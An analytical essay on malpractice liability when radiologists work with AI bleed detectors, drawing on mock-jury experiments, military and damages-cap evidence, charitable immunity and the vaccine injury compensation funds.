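The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong. The false omission rate is the share of the scans the AI clears that contain the abnormality. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* checked a brain-bleed detector used by a British company that reads scans remotely. It found that the detector missed 16 bleeds (14.3 percent of all bleeds) and raised 69 false alarms (5.7 percent of scans without a bleed). These figures imply roughly the following totals.

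| | Bleed | No bleed | Total | Share the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 96 | 69 | 165 | 42% (false discovery rate) |
| AI clears the scan | 16 | 1,141 | 1,157 | 1.4% (false omission rate) |
| Total | 112 | 1,210 | 1,322 | |

The rates Bernstein and colleagues gave their participants, 50 percent and 1 percent, are therefore realistic. The woman's radiologist, who mistook blood for a calcium deposit, also made a realistic mistake. Calcified structures caused 14 of the 69 false alarms in the audit, so a radiologist who works with such a tool gets used to dismissing flags on what looks like calcium.

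The false discovery rate also depends on how common bleeds are. If only 2 percent of a hospital's scans showed a bleed, the same tool would give 171 correct flags and 559 false alarms in 10,000 scans, a false discovery rate of 77 percent. The radiologist's expert could correctly tell the jury that three flags in four are wrong, and the patient's expert could correctly reply that the tool catches 86 percent of bleeds and raises a false alarm on only 6 percent of scans without one. The mock jurors heard only figures that favored the radiologist.

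Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein as saying that many people believe AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". He thinks they forgive a radiologist for contradicting the AI once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the effect of disclosing false alarms better than that of disclosing the false omission rate, which was 1 percent and makes the AI sound extremely reliable. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a good system also missed the bleed, the bleed must have been very hard to see. An experiment could test this by giving some people a false omission rate of 20 percent. If Bernstein is right, they should be at least as forgiving as those told 1 percent, and if the other explanation is right, they should be less forgiving.

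The defense may also weaken as the tools improve. A radiologist who overrides a system has a good excuse if half of its flags are wrong, but nobody has tested how jurors respond to a false discovery rate of 5 percent. Telling jurors that rate might well hurt the radiologist more than not mentioning it.

### Reading the scan once or twice

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues varied how the radiologist worked. In the hypothetical case, a 50-year-old came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the doctors needed to rule out a bleed before giving a blood thinner. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient got the drug, the bleeding worsened, and the patient was left with permanent brain damage.

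Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it. According to the study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 people (75 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist interpreted the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist interpreted it twice. If the number of interpretations made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about twice in 10,000 such experiments.

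The 53 percent is close to the 56 percent who sided with the patient in the first study when no AI was involved. A double reading therefore seems to remove the penalty for contradicting the AI without giving the radiologist extra protection. The second radiologist both looked at the scan again and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that it is unknown whether a double reading would help when the AI also misses the bleed.

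A hospital could adopt this workflow fairly easily, but Bernstein acknowledged in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that radiologists would need more time per scan. He also said his group's work had shown that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone, and forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result might guard against that. But the mock jurors learned only that the radiologist had read the scan twice, not how carefully. In a real case, the patient's lawyer could use the software's timestamps to show how long the first reading took, and jurors would probably give little weight to one that lasted four seconds.

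The jury instructions may matter too. AJMC reports that participants learned beforehand that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists", which is close to the custom test. In a state that uses a reasonable-physician test, jurors might ask whether every radiologist should read scans twice, and a hospital that allows only one reading could look worse.

### Ordering more tests to avoid disagreeing with the AI

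Baird also concludes from these results that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you" (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Patients then undergo follow-up scans and tests they may not need, and everyone pays for them.

In the British audit, the tool raised 69 false alarms in about 1,320 scans. If radiologists ordered another scan after each false alarm instead of dismissing it, they would add about five scans per 100 patients. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull at several hospitals, found a false-alarm rate of 12.65 percent, or nearly 13 extra scans for every 100 patients without a bleed. Some repeat scans after a flag would find real bleeds, so not all of this caution would be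 wasted.

The Bernstein experiments don't show whether doctors actually behave this way, because neither included radiologists as participants or counted the tests that anyone ordered. The closest evidence comes from interviews with ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study of AI that explains its output. One worried about how recording whether doctors accept or reject AI advice could affect legal liability. Two described consulting other specialists before prescribing as protection. But all ten also worried that relying on AI without thinking could be negligent, which would give them a reason not to defer to it. Baird's prediction is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking radiologists to read the same scans with and without a reminder that the hospital stores every rejected flag.

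### When people can blame more than one party

All these experiments put only the doctor on trial, so they can't show whether jurors would rather blame the hospital or the developer. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors get most of the blame. In the research they cite, as summarized in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), people consistently saw physicians as more liable than health care organizations, AI vendors or regulators. Patil and colleagues think this is largely because hospitals are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can write rules for it, and people expect the doctor to know when to trust it and when to override it.

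In McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), Myers compares what is expected of doctors to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying it. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to give doctors checklists, simulation training and data on when the AI has been right. Their article is a commentary and tests none of this. Mock jurors may also blame the doctor for the simpler reason that the doctor is the only person in the story whom patients meet.

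People can blame the doctor and still hold others responsible. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 survey in Romania, 77.4 percent of respondents held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5 percent the developer and 28.3 percent the institution. Respondents could name more than one party. The questions were about responsibility in general, not about who should pay.

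No published experiment appears to have asked mock jurors to divide fault among a clinician, a hospital and a developer. In the closest study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. All four cases involved generative AI. One was about a weight-loss plan, but none involved a clinician.

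About 36 percent of participants gave the AI itself some of the blame in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. One participant had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share would have risen to 55 percent if it had taken over the AI's share, but it fell by 10 points. Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, this change would leave a victim with a $100,000 loss with $75,000 instead of $90,000.

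Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that shifts from an AI to the victim or the user. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, mock jurors moved at least part of its share to one or both of them. Many had only increased everyone else's share in proportion, as American courts often do when a defendant cannot pay. If those proportional increases are not counted as leakage, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers.

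In a hospital, the user would be the clinician, and blame shifted from the AI would make her more of a moral crumple zone. When an AI treats people directly, the patient could also suffer. A juror who wanted to blame Doctronic's AI for renewing the man's lisinopril, but learned that this was impossible, might shift some of the blame to the man for saying that his blood test was fine. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI would not prevent that. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect full damages from anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Utah's draft law would similarly let victims collect in full from whoever controls an autonomous system.

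The evidence from mock jurors is weakest in the case most relevant to health care, which involved a weight-loss plan. Fewer than one in ten answers about that case gave the AI any blame, compared with nearly four in ten about a leaked manuscript.

### How much an online survey can say about a trial

Every case in these experiments ended badly, and participants knew this when they judged the doctor. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how such hindsight affects negligence cases. It quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and even they can see it. Real jurors also judge with hindsight, and would do so when deciding what was "reasonably detectable" under Utah's draft. Telling participants about the bad outcome is therefore realistic for a trial, but it makes the experiments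 a poor guide to how doctors should work.

A doctor's legal risk is the chance of harming a patient multiplied by the chance of being held liable for the harm, and the experiments measure only the second. Suppose always accepting the AI's answer would harm 2 in 1,000 patients, and jurors would blame the doctor half the time. Suppose using her own judgment would harm 1 in 1,000, and jurors would blame her 73 percent of the time. She would lose 1 case per 1,000 patients by accepting and 0.73 by judging for herself. Jurors do penalize disagreeing with the AI, but she is still safer if she disagrees only when she has good reason. In the study of bleeding inside the skull, radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the AI caught, but they found all 45 that the AI missed and raised far fewer false alarms.

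Mock jurors also decide alone, without the deliberation of a real jury. Deliberation could magnify small differences in opinion. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from the people in the *Nature Health* study, at least seven would start out on the patient's side 94 percent of the time after a single reading but only 47 percent of the time after a double one. If the initial majority usually prevailed, the choice of workflow would change the outcome of many more cases than the gap between 75 and 53 percent of individual jurors suggests. Deliberation could also shrink the effect, for instance if one juror who understood false alarms explained them to the rest.

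No participant heard opposing experts argue over the scan, the error rates and what other radiologists do, as jurors at a real trial would. Several hours of that testimony could easily outweigh the effect of one sentence about AI in a short written story. Tobia and colleagues suggest that laypeople might defer to experts who favor AI, but nobody has tested this.

Most real claims settle, but Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict still affects the settlement. If an ignored AI flag raised the woman's chance of winning her $4 million from 50 to 60 percent, her lawyer could ask for about $400,000 more. But the amount also depends on legal costs, insurance limits and how badly the doctor wants to avoid a trial, and none of these experiments included bargaining.

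Real verdicts will eventually provide a check on the mock-jury results, perhaps soon. Berlin's study of lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the time from a new kind of scan's introduction to the first suit over it fell from more than ten years for ultrasound to eight for CT and four for MRI.

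## Doctors and hospitals that patients could not fully sue

American law has at times barred or limited malpractice suits against some doctors and hospitals. Researchers have compared patients who could sue with similar patients who could not, to see whether weaker liability led to worse care. Military doctors gave fewer tests to patients who could not sue them, with no clear sign of harm. State caps on damages may have led to more nonfatal injuries, although most studies find no link between malpractice liability and the quality of care. No published study appears to have examined whether patients knew about these limits or went elsewhere because of them.

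### Military hospitals

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the federal government for injuries connected with their service. Courts have applied this rule even to malpractice at military hospitals inside the United States, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Whether a patient can sue therefore depends on who she is and where she is treated.

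| Patient | Treated by military doctors on a base | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this arrangement to measure how fear of lawsuits affects treatment. They analyzed about 2.45 million hospital admissions from 2003 to 2013, comparing the care active-duty patients received on and off base, then subtracting the same difference for patients who could sue in both places. In one version of the analysis, active-duty patients received about 9 percent less care on base than off, and patients who could sue in both places received about 5 percent less. The bar on suits would account for the difference of about 4 percentage points.

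The subtraction is necessary because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways. For example, *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) found that childbirth care off base used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes.

Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when 15 base hospitals closed and many active-duty patients nearby moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Their treatment became 3 to 4 percent more intensive relative to that of neighbors who had always been able to sue.

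Overall, patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care and 22 percent less diagnostic testing, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The reduction in inpatient care was 2 to 4 percent for urgent conditions, and 4 to 14 percent when Frakes and Gruber included children and older patients.

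The study found no evidence that patients who could not sue did worse on deaths, readmissions or safety incidents, but it does not present this finding as conclusive. Only 0.47 percent of admissions ended in death within 90 days. If the bar on suits had raised that rate by a tenth, it would have caused about one extra death in 2,100 admissions, which is hard to detect. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to be on salary, so these doctors may have less reason to order extra tests even when patients can sue.

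When a service member's relative sues over their care on a base, the government, rather than the doctor, pays any award. Military doctors still treated these patients more intensively, probably to avoid the ordeal of a lawsuit and the mark on their record. This supports Baird's prediction that radiologists will order extra scans rather than contradict an AI system, though none of the military data involved AI.

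### A claims process without a court

In December 2019 Congress let service members file malpractice claims with the military, though they still cannot go to court. The law is named after Richard Stayskal, a soldier who believes military doctors missed several chances to diagnose his lung cancer. According to the Department of War's *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026), lawyers for the service that provided the care decide each claim, a military board hears most appeals, and no judge can review the result. The department caps damages for pain and suffering at $750,000.

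In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the military resolved 80 claims and offered to settle 12. It denied 25 because the care met the standard or did not cause the injury, 27 because the paperwork was incomplete, often for lack of an expert's report, and 11 because they were filed too late. The other five failed for technical reasons.

Nieberg (2026) reported in *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims* that service members and their families had filed 764 claims by May 2026. The military had approved 73 and paid about $15 million of the $400 million that Congress had set aside for a decade. The percentage in the title is a share of all claims filed, including those still under review. The military approved 15.5 percent of the 471 claims it had decided. Nearly 30 percent of malpractice suits against American physicians end in a payment, but lawyers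 screen those cases first.

One of the successful claimants was Lauren Palladini, a soldier who lost her uterus at 22 after an Army doctor cut an artery during a cesarean section. Her claim took about six years. She told Nieberg that she came to see Army medicine as "a system that felt designed to protect itself". Her account shows lost trust, but active-duty patients have little choice of hospital, so the Army did not necessarily lose her as a patient. Frakes and Gruber's data end six years before the law passed, and nobody seems to have tested whether the new process has made military doctors more careful.

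### Caps on damages

Damages caps are a weaker limit than the military's bar, because most apply only to pain and suffering. Caps cover every patient in a state, so researchers have to compare states to study their effects.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps on damages between 2003 and 2005. They measured preventable injuries, such as surgical items left inside patients and serious infections after operations, using federal indicators based on hospital billing records. Certain nonfatal injuries gradually became more common in the five states, but deaths did not rise measurably. According to Jotwell's review of an earlier version of the paper, the injuries increased by 10 to 15 percent relative to 26 states that did not adopt caps in those years.

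In the military data, about 1.5 percent of admissions involved a safety incident of this general kind. If civilian hospitals started from a similar rate, an increase of 10 to 15 percent would mean about two more injured patients per 1,000 admissions. No single patient could notice an increase that small, and a hospital would need good records to detect it.

A widely cited review, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), suggests the opposite. It collected 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals that faced more liability provided better care. Some of the studies covered more than one outcome.

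| Outcome | Studies | Found no link with liability | Found limited evidence, or a link in some analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care.

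The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zabinski and Black found no rise in deaths either, which agrees with 15 of the 20 studies of mortality. Their result belongs in the last row of the table, where 5 of the 12 studies found a link in some analyses. Many earlier studies also covered only the period just after a reform, so they would have missed a gradual decline.

The studies in the review also measured liability in different ways, including insurance premiums, the number of paid claims and changes in the law. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial *JAMA* published with the review, warns that combining the different measures may have biased the result toward finding no effect. Bad care also raises both premiums and claims, so a state with careless doctors can have high liability and poor outcomes at the same time, which would hide any benefit of liability.

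Zabinski and Black acknowledge that some other change in health care or regulation could have caused the increase they found, since the five states adopted caps within about two years of each other. Their finding also relies on billing records, which hospitals write to get paid rather than to count injuries. A small rise in nonfatal injuries after caps is plausible, but the evidence for it depends heavily on these five states.

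Even if liability deters carelessness, a cap may not change much because so little of the cost reaches doctors. Jotwell reports that only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims receives no payment. Insurance usually pays the claims that succeed, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on her own record.

### Newer evidence on liability reform

Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings on changes in state malpractice law in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* They concluded that caps on pain and suffering tend to reduce spending and the use of some treatments, and to attract doctors to a state, without clearly harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the work. The review lists exceptions, including a 2012 study that found more deaths from medical and surgical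 complications, a 2008 study that found more complications in childbirth, and Zabinski and Black's study. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a finding of no effect may only mean that the data were too imprecise to detect one.

The evidence on whether limiting liability reduces testing is mixed. Complete immunity reduced testing in military hospitals, but some studies of caps on damages found no change, and one found that spending on imaging and laboratory tests rose among Medicare patients. A cap limits what a patient can win but does not stop her from suing, so a doctor who fears being sued still has a reason to order extra tests.

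Two other kinds of reform may matter more for AI. One is a limit on joint liability, the rule that lets a patient collect everything from any one defendant. Of nine findings on childbirth outcomes after states adopted such limits, six showed better results and three showed no change, possibly because doctors take more care when a richer defendant no longer covers their share. Utah's draft law on clinical AI would do the opposite for autonomous systems. It would secure compensation, but developers might take less care.

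Other states changed what the law expects of doctors. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that hospital care improved when a state began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. They found no decline in care after states capped damages. In Courtemanche and Garuccio's account, the improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor. This suggests that the standard of care courts apply to AI-assisted medicine could affect patients' safety more than the cap on damages does.

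California raised its cap on damages for pain and suffering to $350,000 in 2023 for cases in which the patient survived, and the cap had reached $430,000 by 2025, according to the AMA's *State Laws Chart I* (2026). It will eventually rise to $750,000. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *CA Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (2022) used an estimate that caps are associated with 16 percent more injuries, and argued that preventing some of those injuries would offset much of the cost of higher awards. California's rising cap offers a chance to test this. If that is right, the state's injury rates should slowly improve relative to those of states that left their caps alone.

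### Charitable immunity

For much of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, patients in many states could not sue a nonprofit hospital at all. Courts called this rule charitable immunity, and it also covered churches, schools and other nonprofits. One justification was that donors had given money to help the sick, and courts should not divert it to pay judgments. Supporters also feared that large awards would force charities to give up good works.

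Massachusetts adopted the rule for a hospital in 1876, relying on English reasoning that English courts had already rejected. Other states followed, and in most of them the immunity was total, according to *The Impact of Changes in Judicial Doctrine*. Some states protected a hospital only from suits by patients who had not paid their full bill. Others protected donated money but let patients collect from what the hospital earned by treating people.

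By the 1940s judges were openly questioning the rule. In *President & Directors of Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942), Rutledge upheld a verdict against a charity and called the earlier cases "almost riotous with dissent". New York's highest court ended the immunity for hospitals in 1957, and New Jersey's followed in 1958. Pennsylvania's supreme court kept it in 1958, in *Knecht v. Saint Mary's Hospital*, but abolished it seven years later, according to Portnoy and Mysliwiec's *Torts* (1965). South Carolina did not limit it for hospitals until 1977.

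By then, many hospitals took in large sums from paying patients and advertised for more, and the public had come to see them as big businesses that did not need a subsidy from the people they injured. Judges and legislators withdrew the immunity. Although it had lasted 80 years or more in some states, there is little sign that hospitals gave it up to win patients.

Hospitals from that period left no data comparable to the modern safety indicators, so it is hard to tell whether care improved once patients could sue. LSU Law's *Hospital Litigation* traces hospitals' interest in quality control to the growth of malpractice suits that followed, but it offers this as a historical account and does not measure whether care improved.

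Some of the protection survives in New Jersey, where the legislature restored limits on nonprofit hospitals' liability soon after the courts removed them. Simpson (2026), in *Nonprofit Hospital Entitled to Liability Cap But Not Immunity*, reports that in June 2026 the state's supreme court allowed a nonprofit health center to use the cap on damages but refused it full immunity.

### Whether patients knew or left

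The closest measure of patients' trust in this research is satisfaction, one of the "other measures" in Mello and colleagues' review, but a patient can be satisfied with her doctor without knowing what she could recover in court. Courtemanche and Garuccio's long list of outcomes includes prices, insurance coverage and the number of doctors, but not whether patients knew about a reform or changed providers after it.

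Few patients probably knew that they could not fully sue. According to the *JAMA* editorial, even physicians have an incomplete understanding of malpractice law and respond poorly to real differences in their malpractice risk. Patients have much less reason to learn the rules before something goes wrong. Nayak (2026) reports in *As States Lose OB-GYNs, Some Look To Limit Medical Malpractice Risk* that at least five states have restricted malpractice suits since 2025, and that patient advocates say such laws often pass with little attention.

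Patients who did know about the limits on suing usually could not avoid them by going elsewhere, because a cap covers every doctor in the state. Charitable immunity would have allowed a better test of whether patients minded where a nonprofit hospital competed with a for-profit one that they could sue, but no study seems to have compared how many patients each attracted. That patients stayed with protected doctors and hospitals is therefore poor evidence that they did not mind the limits.

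### From doctors to AI companies

Doctors have reasons to be careful besides lawsuits. A licensing board can end a doctor's career, colleagues notice bad work, and she has to face the patient she hurt. An AI developer has no medical license to lose, and its engineers will probably never meet a patient whose bleed their software missed. If care held up fairly well when the law shielded doctors, these other pressures may be why, and shielding AI developers with immunity like that in the RISE Act could do more damage than shielding doctors.

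Insurance supports the same conclusion. Most doctors pay very little of their own money when they are held liable, so reducing their liability changes little for them. A developer that pays claims from its own funds, or whose insurer checks its testing, has more to gain from preventing errors, so a cap would weaken its incentive more.

Developers, however, sell to hospitals, which can compare contracts more easily than patients can. One developer may accept liability for its tool's mistakes while a competitor caps its own at $100, and a hospital can choose between them. Patients under a statewide cap never had that choice, so their behavior is weak evidence of how hospitals would react.

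The military evidence also suggests a drawback to making developers fully liable. Doctors who feared lawsuits ordered more tests, and a developer with the same fear could make its software more sensitive. If courts punish missed bleeds but not false alarms, the developer has a reason to have the software flag every doubtful scan and leave radiologists to check them.

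## Drug and vaccine makers under limited liability

American law shields vaccine makers from most injury suits and generic drug makers from most suits over their warnings. People injured by a vaccine can claim from a public fund, but those injured by a generic drug usually get nothing in place of the lawsuit they can't bring. Both kinds of product are still widely used, which might mean that the public accepts limited liability, though many patients have probably never heard of either rule.

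### The vaccine lawsuits of the 1980s

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many parents feared that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) caused brain damage. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview from the health policy research group KFF, notes that sensational television programs added to this fear. According to the Supreme Court, families brought nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 caused a national shortage.

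Few products have as strong a case for limited liability as vaccines. Makers of the DTP vaccine may have faced liability for harm they had not caused, since later research largely failed to confirm that it caused lasting brain damage. Vaccination also protects people who never get the shot, so a shortage hurts many people besides a maker's own customers.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which Congress passed in 1986, limited suits against vaccine makers and the people who give vaccines. It also created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a fund that pays injured people without requiring proof of fault.

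### Who pays into the vaccine fund and who decides

Anyone who wants more than $1,000 from a vaccine maker must first claim from the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The claim is formally against the secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whom Justice Department lawyers defend, and the maker takes no part. One of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decides the claim.

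Suppose a man's shoulder becomes stiff and painful the day after a flu shot and stays that way for eight months. An official table lists shoulder injuries that begin within 48 hours of a shot, so the law presumes the vaccine caused his. He does not have to show the nurse was careless. If his injury were not on the table, he would need a medical theory linking it to the vaccine, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

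The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death. Congress has not raised these amounts since 1986, and inflation has cut their value by about two-thirds. The fund usually pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails.

A $0.75 tax on each vaccine dose finances the injury compensation fund. By September 2025 the fund held $4.66 billion, and that year it earned more from interest than from the tax.

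HRSA, which runs the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that payments totaled about $5.6 billion by August 2026, including legal fees. Special masters and judges had decided 26,670 claims, and about half of the claimants received money. The average award fell from about $842,000 in 1991 to about $138,000 across 1,037 awards in fiscal year 2025, mainly because the fund now handles many milder injuries, especially to the shoulder. Flu shots account for three-quarters of the successful claims filed from 2006 to 2024.

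Over those years, about two people received compensation for every million doses distributed. This rate does not measure how often vaccines cause injury, because about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which HHS has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, and some injured people never file a claim.

The fund appears to deliver money more cheaply than lawsuits do. In 2025 it paid claimants' lawyers $63.8 million, or about 45 cents for every dollar awarded to claimants. Polinsky and Shavell put the legal cost of product liability at more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, though their figure includes both sides' legal costs and the 45 cents excludes the government's. But a decision from the fund takes two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 claims were waiting in September 2025.

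The vaccine tax also does little to deter carelessness, because it is the same for a safe vaccine as for a dangerous one. Congress relied instead on the FDA, which licenses vaccines, and gave HHS a duty to promote safer ones. A pertussis vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s, after the liability limits took effect. So makers were still willing to improve a vaccine, but nobody can tell whether the threat of lawsuits would have made them do it sooner.

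### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) arose from the delay in replacing the old pertussis vaccine. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP shot in 1992, when she was a baby, and was left with lasting disabilities. After a special master rejected her parents' claim, they sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, and argued that the company could have sold a safer design.

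The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 bars suits over side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. Parents suing a vaccine maker argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design exists. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, six to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Act takes the vaccine's design as given, so a maker must prepare the vaccine properly and provide proper warnings, but a jury may not consider whether it should have sold a different design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that this left nobody to ensure that vaccine makers kept up with scientific advances.

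People can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning after going through the fund. Warning claims are hard to win, though, because the Act presumes that a warning was adequate if it met FDA requirements and, much like the learned intermediary rule, does not require the maker to warn patients directly.

### The weaker fund for pandemic products

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 gives companies immunity from liability for vaccines, drugs and devices used in a declared health emergency, including COVID-19 vaccines. Congress worried that companies would not develop emergency products if they risked being sued over them. The only exception, according to the Congressional Research Service, is for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct". Injured people can apply to a separate fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program.

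| | Routine vaccines | Pandemic products |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to judges | HHS staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Time limit for claims | Three years | One year |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's lawyer | The fund usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Yearly decisions by Congress |
| Claims found eligible, of those decided | 13,310 of 26,670 (50%) | 149 of 8,004 (2%) |

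The figures for pandemic products come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) and run to June 1. Weaker claims may explain part of the gap, since few people can find a lawyer to screen and prepare a claim when the fund won't pay for one. But the rules are also much stricter, and COVID-19 products have no table of presumed injuries. GAO, the federal audit office, counted 13,333 claims related to COVID-19, compared with 491 in the program's first decade.

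The pandemic fund had paid 81 people a little over $13 million in total as of May 2026, according to KFF. Three-quarters received less than $10,000, while one person with a rare clotting disorder received $5.9 million. For most people with a COVID-19 vaccine claim, the PREP Act has worked almost like immunity without compensation.

### Vaccine confidence and the shield

Opponents argue that people should not be expected to trust a product if they cannot sue its maker. In *America's War on Medical Freedom*, Malone (2026), a prominent critic of vaccination policy, points out that a farmer can sue a feed mill over a contaminated batch, while a parent whose child is injured by a routine shot must go to a special court where the maker is not a party.

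The Brownstone Institute's *What the Polls Say about the Pharmaceutical Industry and Vaccines* describes a February 2026 poll that reportedly found overwhelming opposition to the liability shield in both parties. However, the institute campaigns against vaccine mandates, and the pollster has not published the results. Without the exact question, it is hard to know what people opposed. People asked whether drug companies should escape responsibility for injuries may well answer differently from people who are first told about the fund and the shortages of the 1980s.

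People can dislike the shield and still trust vaccines. Reuters' *Poll* found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans believe vaccines are safe. According to The Signal's *Poll* (2026), about three-quarters of respondents in a February Reuters/Ipsos survey wanted schools to require vaccination of healthy children. Kirkland explains in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the U.S. Vaccine Injury Compensation Court* that parents who hesitate often do so because they doubt that vaccines are safe. The shield could add to those doubts if parents take it as a sign that makers have something to hide.

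About 95 percent of American kindergartners had received the measles vaccine in the years before the pandemic, more than three decades after Congress limited vaccine makers' liability. The share fell to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. The liability limits cannot explain the fall by themselves, since they were in place throughout, but they may have made other bad news about vaccines easier to believe. About four in five Americans took at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, even though its makers had broader immunity and the fund for compensating injuries was weaker.

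Uptake is a poor measure of trust when schools and employers require the shots. The few studies of the compensation fund's effect on uptake have conflicting results. One from 2006 linked the program to higher immunization rates, while one from 1998 found no such evidence. Rates before and after 1988 are hard to compare because in 1994 the federal government began buying vaccines for children whose families could not afford them. A better test would be to randomly assign parents to hear about the liability shield, the fund, both or neither, and then check whether their children got the next shot.

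The fund may affect public confidence in vaccines. Henrickson (2022), in *Immunizing the Immunizers*, predicted that the pandemic fund's poor record would increase anti-vaccine sentiment. Advisory Board (2019) summarized the opposite worry, that paying for injuries through a special program may lend legitimacy to misinformation. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, has cited the fund's payments of $5.4 billion to 12,000 people while arguing that it no longer works as Congress intended. Such a total can sound like evidence that vaccines are dangerous if it is given without the number of doses.

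### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Kennedy promised to "fix" the vaccine fund and accused it of corruption and inefficiency, according to ASCP's *HHS Secretary Aims To Overhaul National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2025). KFF notes that he offered no evidence of corruption. A story carried by MarketBeat reported that HHS had given an Arizona law firm a $150,000 contract to advise on the program, and that one of the firm's lawyers specializes in vaccine injury cases. HHS also reinstated a Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines, which the 1986 Act had required.

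Kennedy wants the fund to cover more conditions, including autism. In the 2000s the program examined thousands of autism claims and found no credible evidence that vaccines were the cause, and none has appeared since. Adding autism to the table could bankrupt the fund. At $500,000 each, about 9,300 awards would use up the $4.66 billion. Federal estimates suggest that more than 100,000 children born each year in the United States will have an autism diagnosis by age eight. Kennedy can change the table by regulation, but only after an advisory commission has reviewed the change and the public has had 180 days to comment. Opponents can then challenge it in court.

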